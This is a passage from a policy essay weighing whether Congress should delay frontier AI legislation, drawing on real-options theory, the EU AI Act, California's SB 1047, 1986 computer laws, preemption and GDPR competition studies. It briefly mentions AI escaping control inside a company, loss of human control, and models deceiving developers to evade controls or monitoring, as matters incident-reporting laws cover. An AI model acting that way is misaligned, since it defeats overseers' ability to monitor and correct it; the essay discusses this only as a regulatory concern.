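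Rinehart applied the theory to AI bills in February 2025. A regulator can use its authority now or save it for later, so the full value of a new rule includes its effect on the regulator's freedom to respond in future. Rinehart concluded that when technology develops faster than the law, "the best response to a widening pace gap is often to wait".

Critics say the risks of AI are too great for lawmakers to move slowly. Rinehart replied that the government already had plenty of tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart also argued that any rules for speculative risks should come from the federal government rather than rushed state laws, and that for risks to human survival "detection is more important than prevention".

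Parts of this reply support federal legislation. Testing models and reporting incidents are ways to detect danger, and a statute can require both. Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of human control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that the bill would ensure it continued. Rinehart's essay was also aimed mainly at state law, so it supports congressional inaction less than its subtitle, which refers to "the Value of Not Passing AI Bills", might suggest.

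Another weakness of the comparison with finance is that Congress may not have the votes to pass a law later, even though it has the right to. An investor who learns that a project is good can invest in it, and an agency that already has legal authority can similarly act on what it learns.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. There are two periods of equal length, and a proposed statute has a 50% chance of fitting the technology. In each period that it is in force, the statute produces a benefit of 100 if it fits and a harm of 60 if it does not. Having no statute produces neither benefit nor harm. Nobody knows at the start whether the statute fits, but everyone will know after one period.

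If Congress acts now, it has an even chance of gaining 200 over the two periods and an even chance of losing 120, for an expected gain of 40. If Congress waits, it passes the statute in the second period only if the statute fits. This gives it an even chance of gaining 100, for an expected gain of 50. Waiting is better by 10 because it gives up an expected gain of 20 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 30 in the second.

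The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 50 |
| Waiting teaches Congress nothing | 40 | 20 |
| Congress repeals a misfit after one period | 70 | 50 |
| Congress has only an even chance of passing a law that it knows to be good | 40 | 25 |
| A disaster with an expected cost of 30 threatens in the first period, and only a fitting law would prevent it | 25 | 20 |

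Waiting is the better choice only in the original example. If Congress learns nothing by waiting, it makes the same gamble one period later and has less time to benefit from it. Waiting is better than acting now only if it gives Congress more than a two-thirds chance of learning whether the statute fits.

In the last row, the disaster's expected damage is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Congress faces all of that expected damage if it waits but only half if it acts now, because the law it passes has an even chance of preventing the disaster. Acting now becomes better once the expected damage exceeds 20. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do 2,000 in damage is exactly at that threshold.

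The rows on repeal and later passage add the filter back into the example. In the original version, Congress can never repeal a bad law but can always pass a good one when it wants to. In reality, hurdles obstruct both repeal and passage. If Congress is as likely to repeal a law it knows is bad as to pass one it knows is good, acting now is better whatever that likelihood is. At 100 percent, acting now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 50. At 50 percent, the values are 55 and 25, and at zero they are 40 and 0.

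This is because waiting is better only if the statute's expected effect in a single period is negative, assuming Congress is as likely to pass a good law later as to repeal a bad one. Here the expected effect is positive, at 20. The same condition determined when an indiscriminate hurdle does good. Someone who defends waiting despite a positive expected effect has to believe that Congress would find it much easier to pass a good law later than to repeal a bad one. That could be true, since a frightening incident might bring the votes for a new law, while businesses that profit from an existing law would fight to keep it. But this is a claim about politics that doesn't follow from the theory of investment.

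### How the danger sets the date

In Fagan and Khan's model, a crisis can arrive at any moment, and lawmakers choose when a protective law takes effect. The main quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that the crisis arrives in the next period if it has not arrived yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, shows how hazards add up. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month comes to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent.

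When the behavior of citizens is fixed, the best date for the law in Fagan and Khan's model is the moment when the hazard rate *h* reaches this level:

*h* = *rK* / (*B* − *K*)

*K* is the cost of the law and *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a cost matters if it comes a year later. *B* is the benefit of having the law in place when the crisis would otherwise strike. It includes the chance that the law prevents the crisis and how much the law limits the damage if the crisis comes anyway.

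The formula compares two effects of a short delay. Putting off the cost *K* saves *rK* a year. But with probability *h* the crisis comes first, and the country loses the benefit *B*, though it also avoids *K*. Lawmakers should wait while the saving is larger than the expected loss, and act when a rising hazard makes the two equal.

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and a law's benefit in a crisis is 110. If the law costs 10, lawmakers should act once the hazard reaches 0.5 percent a year. If it costs 60, they should wait until the hazard reaches 6 percent. Cheap laws should come sooner than expensive ones with the same benefit. A duty to report incidents is probably much cheaper than a licensing system, but it may prevent less, so cost alone does not determine which should come first.

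Estimates of the hazard differ far more than these thresholds do. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The example puts the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in that time at 75 percent. That is an average hazard of nearly 8 percent a month, which would justify passing both laws before the period began. Someone who puts the hazard at 0.1 percent a year would wait on both. Gan is clear that the 75 percent figure is a judgment, and there is no accident record to use instead.

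Fagan and Khan add an effect that favors earlier laws. People often take precautions that make a law work better, and they take fewer if they expect the law to arrive too late. Residents who expect a flood before a sea wall is built have little reason to invest in homes behind it. Similarly, an AI company has more reason to build a system for tracking incidents if it knows that a reporting duty will begin next year than if Congress might create one someday. But the model assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, and companies racing one another may not share lawmakers' goals. Acting early also carries a risk, since lawmakers who build a wall before they know enough may put it in the wrong place or find that nobody needed it.

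### Postponing the law or postponing the risk

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, introduced option value to environmental economics in separate papers in 1974. Both papers considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land. People can develop preserved land later, but they cannot restore it once they have destroyed it. A planner who expects to learn more about what the land is worth therefore has a reason to wait, even if the planner is not especially averse to risk.

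In this work, waiting means postponing the damaging activity, and that may require a law. Livermore (2013) similarly argued that the US government often treated offshore oil drilling as a choice between now and never, and so overlooked the value of delaying drilling until it knew more about prices, extraction costs and harm to society.

Both kinds of irreversibility matter for frontier AI, because Congress may be unable to repeal a bad statute and the harm from a dangerous model may be permanent. A 2023 White House draft of guidance on cost-benefit analysis suggested that agencies consider real options when regulating exhaustible resources or endangered species, where the harm may be irreversible. The CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from a research center that favors wider use of the method, recommended that agencies consider how easily they could revoke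 a regulation. An analysis that includes only one kind of irreversibility will be biased.

Delay in Congress also does not slow the technology. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Legislative delay stops neither danger. Pausing development stops the second while the pause lasts, but even that helps only if safety researchers use the extra time to develop protections, and nobody knows how productive their work will be.

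*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while it is still learning about the risks. In the model, the best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth makes the best path slower. Although a better technology is worth having sooner, the greater possible damage makes it more valuable to learn about the risks before the technology is everywhere. Companies that do not bear all the damage they cause depart from the best path. The model therefore supports slow adoption, which may require early legislation. The result about faster growth depends on large damages, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks the risks are small.

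Companies can also make a later correction harder. Bocconi University's *When to Step in* describes a study by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren on when regulators should approve an activity in advance and when they should judge it by its results. Their framework fits cases such as Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp for $19 billion, which regulators allowed. Combining two platforms after a merger makes them harder to separate. Similarly, an AI model would be hard to order offline once it was running inside hospitals and banks. Ottaviani and Wickelgren favor rules in advance for digital markets, where uncertainty is high and decisions are hard to reverse. They favor waiting where regulators can observe the results and reverse mistakes easily. They also find that waiting has a drawback, because companies may abandon useful projects if they fear that a regulator will undo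 them later.

### Which laws can wait

Waiting for better information improves some laws more than others. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) modeled legislators who can either wait for information or write a less precise law now. It found that precision raises the value of waiting, and the published version (Deffains and Obidzinski, 2009) concluded that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be. New facts can overturn the details a precise rule depends on, while courts and agencies can fit a general rule to new facts.

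By this reasoning, Congress should take longer over a statute that prescribes particular tests for AI models than over one like the July FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. But a general rule leaves companies less certain about what they must do, as Bennett Moses's example of the car brakes showed. The reasoning applies only to precision about the technology, so Congress need not wait to set an exact deadline for reporting incidents.

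A law's timing also determines how its costs and benefits fall on different groups, as Gersen and Posner (2007) point out in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*. While Congress waits, AI companies avoid compliance costs, and the people their products might harm carry more of the risk. Gersen and Posner argue that timing rules, the legal limits on when legislatures may act, should counter flawed deliberation and legislators' temptation to serve themselves rather than the public.

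A deliberate wait would include a date for reconsidering whether to legislate and a list of things to find out. Johnson and Trump offered neither when they opposed legislation in September 2026. Congress may still learn something from state laws and informal federal testing, but probably much less than it would from incident reports and audits, which it has not yet required.

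## Whether early statutes lock in the wrong rules

Legislators who write detailed rules for a changing technology will get some of them wrong. How much that matters depends on how soon they can correct the mistakes. A rule is locked in when it outlasts the facts that justified it because it is hard to amend or repeal. Anyone who defends congressional delay on this ground has to show that AI would have outgrown the statute Congress was likely to pass, and that the outdated statute would have stayed in force long enough to do more harm than good. AI has already outgrown several rules, but it is less clear how long such rules stay in force.

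### How rules get stuck

A statute has to define what it covers, and legislators often base the definition on whatever technique is in the news. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. New York legislators, probably in response, wrote "distilled" models into the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that developers might find another way to make small but dangerous models, which the act would not have covered. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with the reference still in it, and legislators had to pass a second law in 2026 to remove it. The act had not yet taken effect, so no company had been required to follow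 the old definition.

Once a rule takes effect, companies hire staff, buy software and design products around it. They cannot recover that money, so they may resist a better rule that would make them pay again. Legislators also protect their reputations by defending laws they voted for, according to *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025), which favors a moratorium on state AI laws.

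Congress can leave the details to an agency, but agencies are often slow too. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes the "ossification" of federal rulemaking, in which so many procedures, required analyses and legal risks have built up that agencies often avoid making formal rules. They turn instead to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but give the public less say. An outdated regulation can therefore survive even when the agency's staff know it is outdated.

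Preemption makes these problems worse. While states are free to legislate, a mistake in one state's law affects only that state, and other states can learn from it. A federal law that displaces state laws spreads its mistakes across the country and removes the comparison that might have exposed them. The National Law Review article warns that hasty state laws will trap states "in the technological past" and favors a single federal approach, in the hope that the federal rules would be flexible. If they were not, they would hold back every state.

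### The argument from a moving target

In July 2025, just after the Senate struck the moratorium on state laws, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, asked in *A Moving Target* when it is too early to regulate a fast-moving technology. Leicht argued that legislators base a law on how the best AI works at the time. That determines whether they regulate models, the products built on them or the companies, and whether they impose duties in advance or penalties afterwards. If the technology then develops in another direction, many of those choices will be wrong.

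The main example was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They use more computation for each question, so a developer can improve the answers without training a larger model. Leicht doubted that legislators could have predicted this. Companies can use the same chips for many purposes, so records of who owned them were of little help in predicting it. Effects on jobs, growth and safety are easier to measure, but they appear late, and a sudden jump in capability might do serious damage before anyone had measured any effects.

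That last point is also an argument against waiting. If the effects of a new kind of AI become clear only when it is too late, a legislature that waits for them will act too late. Leicht accepted this, opposed the moratorium and rejected "paralysed inaction", but considered comprehensive regulation premature because getting it wrong could "calcify misguided barriers". That concern applies less to rules on incident reporting, whistleblowers, published safety protocols and outside testing, which depend little on how AI works and would help officials find out how it is changing.

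Leicht's argument therefore supports waiting on the parts of a law that depend on a technical forecast, but it does not justify having no federal statute at all. Leicht cited the EU's AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047, as examples of laws that the technology had overtaken. There is now more than a year of further evidence on both.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned some uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and law enforcement, and required openness about others. This works well enough for a product with one purpose, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT can both screen job applicants and write poems. The Parliament and the member states' governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the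 European Parliament's research service. The EU published the final law in July 2024.

Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), a cutoff known as a compute threshold.

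The threshold soon misclassified models in both directions. It does not count the computation a reasoning model uses when answering, so a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it. Developers also kept training larger models, so more models crossed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

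However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A company above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities do not justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation, without a new act. Under the Commission's preliminary guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it, so the law can cover AI agents that nobody had in mind in 2021. Legislators foresaw that the threshold would become outdated and gave the Commission several ways to respond. If the threshold stays where it is, the Commission is at fault for not using its powers.

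The legislators also worded the duties broadly and left the details to a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply. The code calls for outside evaluations, for instance, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Officials can revise a code more easily than a statute. But following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official technical standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models.

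The high-risk rules, which formed the core of the 2021 plan, ran into worse trouble. Companies were supposed to comply with them by following technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The change took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

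The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2 |
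| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, originally due on August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, originally due on August 2, 2027 |

The EU amended its AI Act a little over eight months after the Commission proposed the change, so an early statute need not be permanent. The amendment was the act's first substantive one, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls most of the changes cosmetic. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. That is a little harsh, because the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified some procedures. Still, White & Case agrees that companies will have about as much work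 to do as before. If Raposo is right about the original rules, the EU has delayed its mistake without correcting it.

For frontier AI, the comparison between the two parts of the act is more useful. The chapter on general-purpose models was added late but started on time, while the high-risk rules, which the Commission had planned from the beginning, slipped by 12 to 16 months. Anyone worried about hasty legislation would have expected the late chapter to do worst. One likely reason it didn't is that its duties are broad and did not have to wait for standards. It is too soon to tell how well the chapter works, because the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports.

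The EU's experience is only partly reassuring about whether Congress could correct an early statute. The Commission itself proposed the postponement, and large majorities supported it. A similar correction in Washington would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

### California's SB 1047

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if the computation cost at least $100 million. It also covered expensive modified versions of existing models. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also placed duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European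 supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

Newsom objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Leicht argued a year later that the most advanced models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under the bill's thresholds.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. In May, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Its limited release in April had led the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release. Mythos may well have been above the line, because Epoch AI relies on estimates and companies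 often do not publish the figures. In that case the law would have covered it, but the public could not easily have checked.

If Newsom had signed the bill, California would probably have had to adjust its threshold by now. That would have been manageable, because CSIS found that the frontier AI laws and bills it compared generally allowed for such updates, and a threshold that misses some models still covers others.

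SB 1047's shutdown requirement is harder to judge. It was among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that the idea had lost support, but a few months later Senator John Kennedy proposed a federal kill switch. The SB 1047 requirement would have applied from the start of training, so it would also have covered models used only inside a company. It may therefore have suited the AI of 2026 better than the threshold did, although legislators abandoned it faster than any other provision. Nobody has tested whether such a switch would work.

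### Two computer laws from 1986

AI laws are too new to show how long a bad rule can last, but two computer laws that Congress passed in 1986 have a forty-year record.

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish hackers. The act made it a crime to access certain government and financial computers without authorization, or to "exceed authorized access" to them. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. As Dickinson recounts, offices were filling with such computers, and employers had rules for using them. Under a broad reading of the act, an employee who checked a social media account at work against company policy could be committing a federal crime. Businesses used the act in ordinary workplace disputes, and prosecutors could choose among a huge number of possible defendants.

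Federal appeals courts disagreed about this reading for years, until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a license plate for personal reasons in a database he had permission to use. The Court ruled 6–3 that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information they are not entitled to obtain, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

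The correction came 25 years after Congress broadened the act. Dickinson presents this as a warning against writing laws for particular technologies, and prefers general law that judges develop case by case. The example fits that conclusion poorly, because the problem came from a vague phrase rather than a technical definition, and judges took decades to agree on what the phrase meant.

The Stored Communications Act failed in a different way, because its rules depended on how people used email in 1986. The act required the police to get a warrant for email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but let them obtain older email with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get. Storage was expensive then and people usually downloaded their messages, so mail left on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. Once providers offered nearly unlimited storage, people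 kept years of private correspondence there, and most of it had the weaker protection.

In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to write a warrant requirement into the statute, but the Senate never passed the bill. Congress could amend the act when it needed to, as it did in 2018 to settle a dispute about whether American companies had to hand over data they stored abroad, but it left in place a distinction between older and newer email that had stopped making sense many years earlier.

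Like a compute threshold, the 180-day line was an exact number used in place of something harder to measure, and both went wrong as computing became cheaper. A compute threshold could be even harder to correct, because judges could set aside the 180-day line only by relying on the Constitution, which may give them no grounds to set aside a compute threshold. They can narrow a phrase such as "exceed authorized access", but they cannot read 10<sup>26</sup> as 10<sup>25</sup>, so only the legislature can change the number unless the statute lets an agency do it.

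Neither law shows that Congress should have waited. Before *Warshak*, it was unclear whether the Constitution protected email held by a provider, but the email privacy law, despite its flaws, had clearly protected people's recent messages for 24 years. Prosecutors also used the computer fraud law against real hackers even while it was too broad. Critics of early legislation tend to count the years a bad provision lasted and overlook what the rest of the statute did in that time.

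### How the proposals of 2023 and 2024 have aged

Policymakers proposed six main kinds of rule for frontier AI in 2023 and 2024. The table gives a judgment on how well each would fit the AI of late 2026 if a legislature had enacted it when it was proposed and never amended it.

| Type of rule | Main change since 2024 | How well it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Models gain ability from computation used when answering | Badly as the only test |
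| Licensing | Officials still lack an agreed test of what is safe | Unclear, because it depends on the test |
| Pre-release duties | Companies use powerful models internally before release | Badly if nothing applies before or after release |
| Published safety plans | Plans now cover internal use | Well, but a plan can promise little |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents can occur without injuring anyone | Well if the definition is broad |
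| Whistleblower protection | Little that affects the rule | Very well |

It is a mistake to treat training compute as a measure of a model's danger, but compute thresholds still serve the modest purpose of sparing small companies from duties meant for large ones. They work better when officials can add or exempt models, as in the EU.

Licensing is the hardest to judge because it was never tried. OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, but neither the EU nor the states with frontier laws adopted it. A license that depended on the tests available in 2023 would have become outdated. An agency free to choose its own tests could have updated them, but officials would then have had a great deal of power over which models people may use.

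Pre-release duties are based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets access to it. That looked reasonable for chatbots, but by 2026 companies were using their strongest models to write code and do research before releasing them, and a model that escapes control inside a company can do damage outside it. Developers also keep changing models after release, so a single test covers less than it used to. Legislators have begun to address internal use. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, included a way for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026)).

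A law that requires companies to publish safety plans avoids locking in the wrong rules because each company describes its own precautions and can revise them. But because of that flexibility, the law can stay up to date for decades without making anyone much safer. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

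Incident reporting rules depend on technical foresight more than they seem to. State definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The June 2026 draft dropped that condition, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. A definition that included those cases and didn't require harm would cover more of what now worries people. But even a narrow duty from 2024 would have produced some reports, and legislators could have broadened it later without much difficulty.

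Whistleblower protection hardly depends on how AI works. It lets employees report dangerous or illegal conduct to the government without losing their jobs. CSIS says it is widely considered effective and cheap, and regrets that New York removed it from the RAISE Act.

The danger of lock-in was therefore a good reason to wait on fixed thresholds and one-time tests, and Newsom had already pointed out the threshold's weakness in 2024. It was a poor reason to wait on incident reports and whistleblower protection, which Congress could have enacted that year with little risk of regret. The gain might have been modest, though, because the rules least likely to become outdated also restrict companies least. Leicht made the same complaint about them, saying that the stakes go "well beyond transparency obligations".

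### When a weak law gets stuck

A weak law can last as long as a strict one, although people usually discuss lock-in as a danger of strict laws. If a weak law preempts state laws, it can also prevent stronger ones.

The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the draft, released a document describing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The document argued that such standards belong at the federal level and noted that state attorneys general would be able to enforce them.

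Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn a floor on AI regulation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify preempting the states. At the rate of progress Epoch AI reported in September, the best score on its capabilities index would rise by about 42 points in three years. During that time, states would be unable to respond with their own laws on model development.

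It was also unclear which laws the draft would displace. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. But the Future of Privacy Forum expected the line between development and use to be harder to draw if the rule required changes to how a company trains or tests the model. This uncertainty might make states hesitate to pass laws that the draft allowed.

But the draft had several protections against going out of date. The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. From 2028, the federal AI standards office would have advised each year on whether to update key definitions, and the Commerce Secretary could have issued detailed rules. Carson's objection is strong for those three years and weaker after that.

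Anthropic's draft bill had less protection of this kind. The company had been circulating it to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the June draft. Anthropic's bill would have displaced state laws on frontier AI, while leaving child safety laws and some others in place. It required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Strengthening the bill's requirements would therefore have taken another act of Congress.

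The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would have given no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the preemption language would probably make court orders restricting frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law.

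One argument for limiting the department's power is that an agency that can rewrite safety standards can also use them to punish companies the president dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft's design to Anthropic's own clashes with the executive branch, and credits the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But Congress can limit an agency's discretion without removing it, for example by requiring public evidence for a new standard and letting companies challenge it in court.

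Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. Revising the language would deal with part of the criticism. The later proposals would depend on Congress passing another AI law after this one, and members who had just voted for a federal framework might consider the subject finished.

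A weak law might even be harder to correct than a strict one. Companies that find a rule burdensome have money and a clear reason to press for changes, and the EU relaxed its timetable before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. A stricter rule would benefit the general public, who are much harder to organize. Advocacy groups can partly offset this. Carson's group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, and the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan revised by December no longer overrode stronger state laws. The group won that change while the bill was still a proposal. If it had already been law, they would have needed a new majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

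## Whether regulation would protect the largest AI companies

Critics of early AI legislation often predict that it would entrench established companies, giving them a lasting advantage over newcomers. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to help write the rules that are supposed to control them. If that is right, congressional delay has kept the market more open than a statute would have.

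### Costs and capture

The simplest way regulation could protect the largest AI companies is by imposing a cost that does not depend on a company's size. Suppose a statute costs every AI company $5 million a year in lawyers, audits and reports. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but 0.1 percent for one with $5 billion. If both made a 10 percent profit before the law, the small company now makes nothing, while the large one loses 1 percent of its profit. The small company may close, and investors may decide not to fund another like it.

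The large company does not necessarily benefit, though. At the same profit margin, it needs $50 million in new sales to recover its own $5 million, which means winning all the sales of one such rival or some of the sales of several. It should want this kind of rule only if the rule would drive out many competitors.

The other route is capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. Dickinson builds on two older works. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why the public rarely prevents this. If a rule cost each of 250 million adults $2 a year and gave the money to five companies, each company would gain $100 million, enough to pay for a very large lobbying campaign, while hardly any of the adults would spend a week fighting the rule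 to save $2.

Regulatory capture does not always shut out newcomers. An industry might lobby for a licensing requirement that few rivals could meet, or for a weak federal law that overrides strict state laws. The weak law would also free small companies from the state laws, so it could benefit the largest companies without entrenching them.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

Frontier AI laws are too new for economists to have measured their effect on competition. The best-studied comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organizations collect and use personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

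In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular sites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after GDPR took effect, sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both effects had disappeared in the market as a whole, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before.

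The reversal is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, and there was no clean group of unaffected sites to show how many they would have added anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed their compliance when they saw no fines. Johnson and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the short-term figures, which don't show whether firm enforcement would have made the concentration permanent.

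Websites may have favored large vendors partly because those vendors seemed legally safer. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way, even if the law exempted small suppliers.

Studies of profits also found an uneven burden. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), companies exposed to GDPR lost 8 percent of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice that, while large ones were relatively unaffected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws lessons for India, cites a later, much lower estimate of 2.1 percent for technology companies. It also cites evidence that companies cut their data storage by 26 percent, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It treats the heavier burden on small companies as the robust finding and the total cost as modest. *The Impact of the General Data Protection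 Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found small websites vulnerable, but the effect did not change steadily as sites got larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps was a greater loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

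In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected that the study had no control group and had missed another cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to meet a minimum technical standard, then removed outdated ones. The first large drop, of 116,654 apps in one day, came almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before.

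The objection badly weakens the estimate of how many apps GDPR drove out. It weakens the estimate for new apps less, because launches on Apple's store also fell by about half. But launches had begun to fall in 2017. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, which is plausible but hard to prove. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had already developed.

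GDPR is an imperfect guide to frontier AI law. It covers organizations of every size, down to individual app developers, and it reduced their revenue by restricting targeted advertising. A law on safety plans and incident reports would mostly add paperwork and testing for a few companies. The GDPR studies are therefore good evidence against imposing the same duties on every business that uses AI, but much weaker evidence about a statute limited to the largest developers.

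### When only large developers have duties

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. State frontier laws such as New York's do this with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Under that threshold, the company with $50 million in sales in the earlier example would pay nothing and the law would burden only its large competitor, so fixed costs would favor the newcomer.

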